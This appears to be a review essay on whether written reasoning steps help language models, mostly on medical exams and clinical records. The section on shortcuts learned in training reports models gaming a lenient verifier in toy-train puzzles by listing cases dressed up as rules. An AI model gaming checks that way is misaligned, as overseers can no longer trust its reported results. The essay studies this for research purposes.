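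Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected written steps to do harm, so their results don't show how often that happens. On one of the six tasks, spotting that two statements contradict each other, steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences. Still, the problem with learning from examples seems to extend to newer models. Zheng et al. (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found that models did worse with steps than with direct answers when they had to infer a pattern from examples in the prompt, and that reasoning models with long traces did not fully overcome the problem.

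Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Chain*, tested whether models need orderly steps. When they shuffled the sentences in the worked examples they gave GPT-3.5, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell only from 74.6% to 74.2%. Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar when they scrambled the traces in their training data. But the shuffled examples still contained all the same sentences, and GPT-3.5 could write its own steps in a sensible order, so the result is better evidence of how models use examples than of whether they need orderly steps.

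Ding and colleagues also tried prompts that invited the model to take shortcuts, meaning the efficient tricks experienced problem-solvers use, such as estimating or eliminating options. One of these prompts raised GPT-3.5's average on arithmetic from 65.6% to 80.1%. However, the baseline prompt ended with "The answer is", whereas GPT-3.5 could still write some working when told to use a shortcut. The experiment may therefore have compared brief steps with none, in which case the gain is evidence that written steps help. It doesn't test whether models avoid misleading shortcuts, because the tricks were valid for these problems.

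### Do reasoning models do better?

Most of these models are now out of date, and developers have since trained models to reason at length. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes a simple way to measure whether this helps. The researcher adds one or two irrelevant numbers to a maths problem and calculates the share of its accuracy that the model loses:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

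where *A* is accuracy on each version. A model that works from the relevant facts should lose little.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran a similar test on 38 models, using 60 unpublished problems in graduate-level economics. Each problem had a version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that did not change the right answer. Half of the prompts ended with "Provide a complete explanation."

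The irrelevant passage reduced average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6% without that request and from 62.2% to 49.1% with it. By the formula above, the models lost 21% of their accuracy in both cases. Asking for an explanation made the answers more accurate but no more robust, which is much the same pattern as in Shortcut Suite.

The two prompts differ less than they appear to, because the models explained themselves 58% of the time even when not asked to. Akimitsu also found that models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode. The two types of model differ in other ways too, but neither result gives much sign that reasoning protected the models.

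When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage also reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning, from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share in which the final answer followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed, at about 85%, so a reader who checked only that would have seen almost no sign of the decline.

Testing the same model with reasoning switched on and off gives a cleaner comparison. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and the open model Qwen3 32B judge sources this way. Statistics can make a source look credible even when they are impossible. In both modes, all four models treated impossible statistics almost exactly like valid ones, so reasoning did not correct this weakness.

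Results on other tasks are mixed. Two papers used theory-of-mind questions, which ask what someone in a story knows or believes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps, partly because Claude did better with reasoning switched on. It also warns that Claude with reasoning off is not the same as a model never trained to reason, and that the form of some questions may reveal the answer.

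*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Difficult questions tend to produce longer traces, so difficulty could explain both, but limiting trace length helped. The paper also describes a shortcut on multiple-choice questions, where models often started from the options and worked backwards to justify one. They did better when they had to reach an answer before matching it to the options.

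*BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions, shows a similar split. Extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and changed it after more reasoning.

### Shortcuts learned in training

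Reasoning models may have their own shortcuts. If the check that decides the reward in outcome-based training is too lenient, a model can learn to pass it without doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested for this with puzzles about toy trains. The model reads a list of facts, such as that train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. It must then state a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

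A model asked to find a rule for sorting trains can instead label them individually, writing "train 0 goes east". Such an answer passes a check that only tests whether the given trains are sorted correctly. Helff and colleagues therefore checked every answer twice, the second time after renaming all the trains and cars. The renaming breaks answers that list the old names without affecting general rules.

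GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models without outcome-based training never produced such lists in 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 produced four and the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368, mostly on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Between low and high effort, GPT-5 mini's share of puzzles solved with a proper rule also rose, from 55% to 80%, so the rise in shortcuts alone doesn't show that more reasoning makes a model less honest. The extra reasoning produced roughly 250 more proper solutions and 80 more shortcuts. That is a good trade for someone who can run the stricter check, but someone with only the lenient check would not know which solutions to trust.

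Some of GPT-5's lists were written in the form of a rule but named individual cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may encourage models to hide what they are doing. A simpler explanation is that the model used the form of a rule because the prompt asked for one.

The comparison between models can't show that training caused the shortcuts. OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so the researchers had to presume which of its models had this kind of training. Two of the three open OLMo models tested did have it and produced no lists.

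Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a small OLMo model on the train puzzles that differed only in which check decided the reward. In the copy trained with the lenient check, scores on the two checks rose together for about 250 training steps, then the lenient score kept climbing while the strict one levelled off. After 500 steps, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale that goes up to 10. The copy trained with the strict check never developed a gap.

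This is good evidence that a flawed reward can teach a shortcut, although it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies the same problem using hidden hints in the training data and a biased check. It tries to detect shortcuts from how early a model commits to an answer. Under its definition of shortcut reasoning, the written steps still look like a plausible route to the answer.

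Multiple-choice exams can have the same problem. Grading only the letter of the answer gives full marks to "ring-shaped rash after a hike, so B", just as the lenient check accepted a list of trains. A test similar to renaming the trains could reward a model only if it also answers correctly when the patient's allergy is changed.

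## Whether written steps make medical answers more accurate

Written steps could produce more right answers even if they do little to prevent shortcuts. Savage and colleagues found a gain with GPT-3.5, but the steps may not have caused it, because only the step-by-step prompt included worked examples. A fair test needs examples in both prompts, since examples alone can help a model by showing what sort of answer the researchers want.

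### The first exam results

For their 2023 paper, Singhal and colleagues gave Flan-PaLM example questions, either with only the answers or with steps leading to the answers. Including the steps did not improve accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA. The researchers suggest that many lines of reasoning can lead to a given answer, and a model that writes only one may miss the best one.

They then had the model write 11 chains of thought for each question and chose the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, raised the MedQA score by more than 7% compared with prompting with ordinary examples. It also helped on MedMCQA but lowered the PubMedQA score.

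Voting over many chains can improve accuracy even when using a single chain does not. In the notation used earlier, a single chain gives one random draw from $P(a \mid q)$, whereas a vote estimates which answer has the highest probability. If a model reaches the right option in 40% of its chains and each of three wrong options in 20%, a vote over a very large number of chains would almost always be right. If a wrong option were the most common, voting would reduce accuracy, which may be what happened on PubMedQA.

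Disagreement between chains was also a useful warning sign, and a doctor could use it without reading any of the steps. When Singhal and colleagues generated 41 chains per question and withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the remaining MedQA questions rose to 82.5%.

In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues had tried similar methods with OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 scored 60.2% on MedQA, 62.7% on MedMCQA and 78.2% on PubMedQA, passing all three. Those results came from combining several techniques, including worked examples and voting, so they don't show how much the steps contributed. The team also had experts examine the steps, and concluded that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, could often read a question correctly, recall the relevant knowledge and reason with it.

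### Two large studies with opposite results

Exam questions are tidier than the notes in a patient's file. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included making a diagnosis, extracting information from a text, answering questions about it and summarising it. They used two prompts, one asking for only the final answer and the other asking the model to work step by step first.

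Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower when they wrote out steps. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 44.2 to 42.1. Thirteen models improved, ten of them by less than a point. When the researchers reworded the prompts in four ways and retested four of the models, writing steps still lowered their scores.

In contrast, Kim et al. (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. They tested 11 models on seven tasks and defined a hallucination as any output that is false, illogical or unsupported by medical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share of hallucination-free outputs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

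The two percentages measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Wu et al. counted models whose average score fell, even slightly, while Kim et al. counted comparisons in which the improvement was statistically significant.

The tasks also differed. An earlier version of the paper by Kim et al. describes seven tests from a collection called Med-HALT. In one, the model has to identify that none of the options is correct. In another, the prompt suggests an answer that may be wrong, and the model has to assess it. A third contains nonsensical questions. In the other four, the model has to match medical papers to their titles or web links. Written steps could help on the first few tests, because a model that goes through the options one at a time has a chance to reject each of them.

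Kim et al. conclude that written reasoning lets models check their work and catch errors. That explanation is plausible, but a higher score isn't enough to establish it.

### Models that reason in both conditions

Neither DeepSeek-R1's 2.1-point drop nor Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain measures the difference between reasoning and not reasoning, because both models reason by default. DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so its drop compares reasoning followed by an answer with reasoning followed by more steps and then an answer.

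Wu and colleagues' results contain a better test because they cover several sizes of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, with its reasoning mode on and off. The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off, answer only | Reasoning off, steps requested | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, steps requested |
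|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Switching reasoning on raised the score at every model size, by 1.7 to 6.1 points, when the prompt asked only for an answer. Asking for written steps lowered the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the average drop was larger when reasoning was on.

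So the paper's title is an overstatement. In these tests, Qwen3 did better on clinical texts when it used the reasoning it had learned in training, and usually did worse when the prompt also asked for steps in the response. A reader who knew only that 82 of 95 models did worse "with chain of thought" might switch off the reasoning mode, which would have lowered the score of every model in the table.

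GPT-4o has no such mode, so its results give a cleaner comparison of direct answering with written steps. Its score fell 3.5 points when it wrote out steps, because of either the steps themselves or something that came with them.

### Records, exams and marking

One possible reason is that many tasks that use patient records need little reasoning. If a note says that a patient takes 500 mg of metformin twice a day, the model only has to find the drug, the dose and the frequency. Sprague and colleagues found that written steps help mainly with calculation and logic, and this task involves neither.

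Medical tasks that do involve calculation fit the same pattern. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (2026) tested many open models on MedCalc-Bench, where the model reads a patient's note and computes a number from it. Raising the limit on how many tokens each model could write gave it more room to reason and improved results. Models with extra medical training usually did worse on this test than general-purpose models, although they tended to do better on the question-answering tests.

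The scoring method may also have lowered the scores of models that wrote out steps. For question answering and summaries, Wu and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Start doxycycline" and the model answers, "He should take doxycycline, because the anaphylaxis rules out amoxicillin," the model has named the same drug, but most of its words don't match the reference. Wu and colleagues left the steps themselves out of the ROUGE scoring, but a model may also write a longer final answer after writing several lines of explanation.

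Information extraction had a strict scoring rule too. A model got credit for an item only if it also got all of the item's details right. Diagnosis and other classification tasks used plain accuracy, which long wording affects less.

Some models probably lost points because software couldn't find a usable answer. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time when asked for steps, which suggests that others fell short. In early trials for *Medmarks*, a comparison of 61 models on medical tests, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that their software marked some right answers as wrong because of their format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer, so the team wrote a more flexible marking program.

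Formatting might explain why the 32B version of Qwen3 lost about 6.5 points in both modes when asked for steps, while the 30B version lost 1.6 points in one mode and gained 0.7 in the other. The two models are almost the same size, so it seems unlikely that one would be so much worse at reasoning in words.

But some of the traces contained serious mistakes. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in traces from three difficult tasks, one on predicting deaths and two on diagnosis. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 and mostly agreed with o3. In some traces, the model had treated a past illness as a current one.

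These errors don't show that writing steps caused the wrong answers. A model that answers directly might also confuse a past illness with a current one, but nobody would see it happen. To show that the steps caused the errors, researchers would need to find cases where the model answered correctly without steps but made such an error with them.

### Weak models

Wu and colleagues also grouped the models by their answer-only scores and found that the average loss in accuracy from asking for steps shrank steadily from the weakest group to the strongest. Individual models often did not fit this pattern. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had the largest gain, 2.2 points, while a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion lost 8.7.

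*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using Google's Gemma 3 models and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training. The test had 7,663 questions from five sources, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The models had to answer from memory, without the study abstracts that usually come with the PubMedQA questions.

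The researchers compared direct answering, ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a vote over five reasoning chains. They also tried forcing the model to reason for longer. If its steps fell below a minimum length, the next prompt repeated the question and the steps so far and told the model to keep thinking. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Direct | Steps | Vote over five chains | At least 128 tokens | At least 1,024 tokens |
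|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 58.1 | 80.1 |

Ordinary steps lowered Gemma 1B's accuracy by 6.9 points and Gemma 4B's by 3.9, but raised Gemma 27B's by 3.1. Random guessing would score about 28% on this mix of questions, so the smallest model did no better than guessing when it wrote steps. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula conclude that steps help only if a model is large enough to reason coherently.

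The paper's own table casts doubt on the idea that small size prevents a model from benefiting from written steps. With at least 1,024 tokens of steps, Gemma 1B scored 46.2%, 11.6 points higher than when it answered directly.

The results in the 128-token column are even harder to explain. The method starts with the same prompt as ordinary steps, and the researchers say that responses usually ran to between 100 and 200 tokens, so many would have needed no second prompt. The two methods should give similar results, but Gemma 1B scored 37.1% with this one and 27.7% with ordinary steps. Answers that the software couldn't read don't explain the gap, because they made up no more than about 2% of the total. Something else about the procedure must have affected the score, and until someone identifies it, the 6.9-point loss is weak evidence that steps harm small models.

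The same comparison on 655 questions from Israeli medical board exams is useful because the models are less likely to have seen them in training. MedGemma 27B rose from 48.1% to 54.5% with ordinary steps and to 60.3% with at least 1,024 tokens. Gemma 1B fell from 28.4% to 21.5%, although that difference could be due to chance. No model reached the pass mark of 65% by any method.

### Long traces

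For each of four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by the length of the model's written steps and compared the scores with and without steps in each group. Steps lowered the scores more as they got longer. For GPT-4o, the loss rose from roughly 5% of the answer-only score to 15%.

Warner and colleagues also found that models tended to write more on questions they got wrong. Here too, harder questions could explain both the longer answers and the errors. Wu and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by comparing the two prompts on the same questions. But a model might also write a long trace because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case stopping it earlier wouldn't help.

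Experiments that set the length of the steps avoid some of this uncertainty. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, asked the 7B version of Qwen2.5 for steps of 100 to 600 words. Accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose up to about 200 or 300 words and then fell. They also had two small models choose whether to write steps for each question, on the grounds that many medical questions only require recalling a fact. This usually saved time with little loss of accuracy. Compared with always writing steps, it lowered one model's MedQA score from 64.7% to 64.0% and the other's from 57.1% to 54.6%.

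Whether long reasoning helps may depend on whether the model is given the necessary facts. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested this on 1,000 PubMedQA questions, with and without the relevant abstract. Without the abstract, MedGemma 27B scored 43.3% when it answered directly and 50.0% when it wrote at least 1,024 tokens of steps. With the abstract, it scored 74.7% directly, 77.4% with ordinary steps and 70.1% with at least 1,024 tokens. Gemma 27B, also given the abstract, scored 60.0% directly, 68.4% with ordinary steps, 72.2% with at least 256 tokens and 61.3% with at least 1,024.

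The researchers think the long reasoning made models less confident in answers they had correctly taken from the abstract. That seems likely, because each model is instructed to keep thinking after it has finished its argument, and it may treat this instruction as a sign that its answer was wrong. The result may therefore apply less to reasoning models that write long traces without being told to continue.

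The other experiment on token limits had a similar result. Prompting two small medical models to revise their PubMedQA answers repeatedly made them less accurate. As one of the models made more revisions, the right answer appeared among them more often, but the final answer was right less often because the model dropped right answers it had already given.

This may help to reconcile the two large studies. The tasks with patient records supply the facts, so a long argument gives the model more chances to drift away from them. Wu and colleagues measured this drift by using software to pick out the medical concepts in each record and each trace. If $C_x$ is the set of concepts in the record and $C_r$ the set in the trace, then

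$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

is the share of the record's concepts that the trace mentions. Suppose a record contains a rash, a hike, an anaphylactic reaction and amoxicillin. A trace that mentions only the rash and the hike has a coverage of 50%.

The loss from steps was smaller when coverage was higher, but this may not mean that telling models to mention everything in the record would help. Answer-only scores also rose with coverage, so high coverage may partly be a sign of an easy record. A model can also mention a fact without using it, as in the Lyme disease example, where the rule text included the allergy and then a statement that it made no difference.

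### How much reasoning recent models need

Few studies test one of the best commercial models on the same medical questions at several levels of reasoning, and most of these use questions that leave little room for improvement.

Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, used 260 paywalled questions about eye medicine, which the models were less likely to have memorised. GPT-5 scored 95.0% at low reasoning effort, 95.4% at medium and 96.5% at high, a difference of four questions between low and high. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, improved from 77.3% to 83.1%, or 15 questions.

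OpenAI also offered a minimal setting, at which the models produced no reasoning tokens. Antaki and colleagues tried it on 26 questions, found that it did worst for all three sizes of GPT-5, and left it out of the main test. That was sensible for finding the best settings, but it meant the main test couldn't show how much reasoning adds by comparing the same model with and without it. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, scored 86.5%, but it differs from GPT-5 in many other ways.

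*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes that ChatGPT users could choose between. Each mode answered 193 questions from a sample paper for a British internal medicine exam, three times each. The faster Instant mode got 94.8% of its 579 answers right (30 wrong), and the Thinking mode got 97.2% right (16 wrong).

It's debatable whether this difference is real. When the researchers took the majority result for each question, the two modes differed on only seven questions. Thinking was right on six of those and Instant on one. If the modes were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. But a second analysis of all the individual answers found a significant advantage for Thinking. The most likely explanation is that Thinking is slightly more reliable on questions that both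 modes can usually answer.

Even Instant explained each answer, and it may have written some of the explanation before choosing. So this study also compares more reasoning with less, and it can't show how well GPT-5.2 would do if it had to reply with a single letter. OpenAI has since released newer models.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83.7% with reasoning on and 81.5% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 77.5% with reasoning on and 77.6% with it off, but reasoning raised its score on diagnosis from 78.0% to 85.0% and lowered its score on one set of mental health questions from 83.5% to 79.3%. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of Qwen models, found only small gains from reasoning on MedQA and a second set of exam questions.

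The largest gain came from a test of anatomy in medical scans. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, ChatGPT-5's score rose from 60.7% in normal mode to 77.6% in thinking mode. Having more room for improvement can't fully explain this gain, because Grok 4 started even lower, at 47.4%, and reached only 49.5%. Perhaps Grok 4 lacked the knowledge the questions required, which more reasoning can do little to supply.

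Open models are easier to test across many levels of reasoning. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) tested 630 combinations of model, dataset and reasoning limit, and found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the limit. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of points, so going from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 gains about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Questions about neurology and digestive diseases needed more reasoning than questions about the heart.

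Warner and colleagues found that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models nearly always did better as their reasoning effort went from low to medium to high. In the experiment on token limits, reasoning models also did better with higher limits on difficult tests such as MedXpertQA, which offers ten possible answers to each expert-level question, but they gained little or nothing on PubMedQA. Models not trained to reason usually stopped after 500 to 1,000 tokens, so a higher limit made no difference to them.

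Part of the gain from a higher limit may come from letting the model finish. In that experiment, the software cut off any trace that reached the limit and made the model answer at once. A model interrupted mid-argument may do worse than one that planned a short argument. The effort settings on gpt-oss and GPT-5 avoid this problem because they let the model adjust how much it writes.

These results favour leaving reasoning on when a doctor asks a model difficult questions, since it often helps and seldom does much harm. The best models now do so well on ordinary exam questions that the reasoning setting hardly affects their score.

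## Whether medical exam scores survive when shortcuts are removed

A model can pass a medical exam without working through the cases by relying on stock phrases. It may also eliminate options that look wrong until one is left, even if it couldn't produce the answer without seeing the options, or it may have memorized the questions during training.

An examiner can test for these shortcuts by changing the questions. Adding a fact that rules out the usual answer will catch a model that relies on familiar phrases. Changing or removing the options makes elimination harder, and a model can't recall answers to new questions. But these changes can also make a question harder for someone who reasons well, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model was using a shortcut. A doctor also needs to check that each altered medical question still has one right answer, whereas anyone who reads English can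 check the sentence pairs in Shortcut Suite.

### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, always with a chain-of-thought prompt.

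| Model | Original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Net loss (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 61.8 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6 | 58.8 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3 | 48.5 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 26 |

The paper is inconsistent about which model had which of the losses of 18, 23 and 25. The order here follows its main text, and Scimex's news summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, also links the 18 to ChatGPT. The inconsistency doesn't affect the most important comparison, which is between the reasoning models and the others. The two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, fell from 94% to 82% on average, while the other four fell from 87% to 53%. By the formula used earlier for irrelevant numbers, the reasoning models lost 13% of their accuracy and the others lost 39%.

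All six models wrote out steps, so steps alone did not protect the four models other than R1 and o3-mini. Training in long reasoning may have protected those two, but they differ from the other four in many other ways. The sample is also small, and R1's loss of six questions is only just statistically significant. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals fit a set of 74 questions, not 68.

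The two versions don't require quite the same clinical reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that reasons should therefore do equally well on both. Exam questions usually ask for the best option, which a candidate can find by comparing the four. To choose "None of the other answers", the candidate has to decide that each of the others is wrong outright. That 32 of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check suggests that this difference matters, presumably because another option was often acceptable once the best one had been removed.

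Models may also have learned that "none" is rarely the right answer in exams. It was the right answer to all 68 altered questions, so a model's score on them was the percentage on which it chose "none", whatever it knew about medicine. Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors, so the study can't show how much a careful person's score would also have fallen.

The test can also miss a shortcut. Suppose the same change removes doxycycline from the options in the Lyme disease question. A model that goes straight from the rash to doxycycline, ignoring the allergy, will not find it in the list and will correctly choose "None of the other answers".

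Later tests found similar weaknesses in other models. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that scores fell substantially when no option was correct. Only one model improved, and only on the Polish questions. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 2,382 questions and had models answer without reasoning steps. Most models had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing.

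*CLEAR* (2026) comes closer to showing whether written steps help on such questions. Most of the 17 models it tested were more accurate when they wrote out steps, especially on MedQA. But it measures accuracy separately from how often a model picks "None of the Above" when the right answer is absent, so the gain may not extend to the altered questions.

Models also make mistakes when they explain why they rejected an option. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on Spain's exam for trainee specialists and found that right answers frequently depended on rejecting a wrong option for a wrong reason. The models' confidence did not indicate when they had made these errors. Another model judged the reasons and was sometimes wrong. In one case, it marked three models down for giving the same reason as a physician.

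### Memory of the test

Removing the options altogether has an even larger effect. *From Small to Large* tested fourteen recent models this way, using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with extra medical training fell the most. This drop overstates how much models rely on elimination, because people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, and some questions make little sense without their options.

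The same researchers also tested whether the models had memorized the questions, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions before, although a distinctive set of options can make the question guessable. The models' accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that their exam scores didn't come mainly from memory.

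This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may benefit from having seen a question in training without being able to reproduce it. New questions are a better test. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six leading models wrote new exam questions and answered one another's. On 90 of these, models scored 94.4% and physicians 85.6%. Questions written by models may follow the patterns that models handle best, but the models can't have memorised them from an old exam.

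Very high MedQA scores are also hard to interpret because some of the questions are incomplete or ambiguous. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the 63 MedQA questions that o1 got wrong back to the question banks they came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed for the answer. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. One of these, about a baby with a heart murmur, fit two conditions until the editors added a sign that pointed to the right one.

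Neither o1 nor o3-mini flagged a problem in any of these 26 questions, and GPT-5.2 flagged only a few. The audit did not cover the questions that o1 got right, so MedQA probably contains more flawed questions. A model that reasons only from the text should get some of them wrong, so a score close to 100% would be better evidence of memorization than of skill.

### Questions without their pictures

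Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on questions that come with a medical image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. When they removed the images from 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. On 1,141 questions from another journal, *JAMA*, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Many of the *JAMA* questions describe the patient in enough detail to answer without the picture, so the smaller drop isn't necessarily a sign of a shortcut.

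The researchers therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Some asked only, "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. GPT-4o usually responded as a doctor would want, by saying that it couldn't see an image and refusing to answer, so it scored 3.4%.

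Further changes to the options show where GPT-5's advantage came from.

| Change to the options | GPT-5 with image (%) | GPT-5 without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| New order | 70.9 | 32.0 |
| One wrong option replaced with an unrelated one | 69.7 | 33.1 |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9 | 20.0 |

Unrelated wrong options made the questions easier when GPT-5 had the image, as one would expect, but without the image they made it do worse, until it was only guessing. So the clue must have been in the original set of options. Gu and colleagues think GPT-5 may have remembered the published questions, or the right answer may have stood out from the others in some way.

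Changing the order of the options mattered less. GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image, and its score with the image rose slightly. Du and colleagues found that reordering the options lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by only 0.2 points across 15 medical datasets, even though it changed 10.3% of the model's individual answers.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with pictures of another disease from the answer choices, which changed the right answer. This is much like swapping the drugs in the Lyme disease question. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the drop may be because the new pictures, which came from a web search, were harder to read. In the examples printed in the paper, some of the wrong answers still name the original disease, as expected if the model used a shortcut, but others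 name a third disease.

In these tests, the researchers told models to give only the chosen option. When they asked for steps on about 100 questions from two collections, accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. The steps sometimes described things that weren't in the image, and when a model misread an image at the start, its reasoning tended to reinforce the mistake. GPT-5 also described findings in images it had never received. But some of these descriptions came from asking GPT-5 to explain itself after it had answered. Like Claude's account of carrying the one, those are not direct evidence about written steps.

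### Irrelevant details about the patient

Real patients come with many details that exam writers leave out. In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 add such details to MedQA questions to mislead another model. GPT-4 could appeal to stereotypes about a group of patients but had to leave the right answer unchanged. It had up to five attempts at each question, and after each failure it could read the other model's written steps and confidence scores.

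One question described a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, whose blood contained the curved cells typical of sickle cell disease. The tested model answered correctly at first. GPT-4 then added to the question that the family was poor, believed in herbal remedies and came from a region where another blood condition, HbC, is common, and the tested model changed its answer to HbC.

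The test covered seven models and 1,181 questions. Accuracy fell with each round of attempts, but by less each time. After five rounds, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored close to 76.6%, the average human score on the ordinary US licensing exam. Ness and colleagues did not test doctors, who might also lose points on the altered questions.

A model might also change its answer by chance, or because any added text distracts it. To check, the study used control versions with similar sentences but different details, such as parents who were researchers and believed in modern medicine. It did this for only a few cases its doctors had picked as interesting, and only the sickle cell case clearly passed. So the overall fall in accuracy shows that these models were easy to distract, but it is weaker evidence that stereotypes were the reason.

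All the models wrote steps before answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether steps helped. Ness and colleagues checked the steps of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in cases where the answer had changed. The steps mentioned none of the added details in 10% to 20% of these cases, and left out at least one in most of them. The first figure is more worrying, because when GPT-4 had added several details, some of those left out may not have affected the answer.

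### Exceptions to a familiar rule

A more direct test is to write questions in which the usual response is wrong. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions, called mARC-QA, for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They designed the questions around the Einstellung effect, the psychological tendency to get stuck on a familiar approach when a better one is available.

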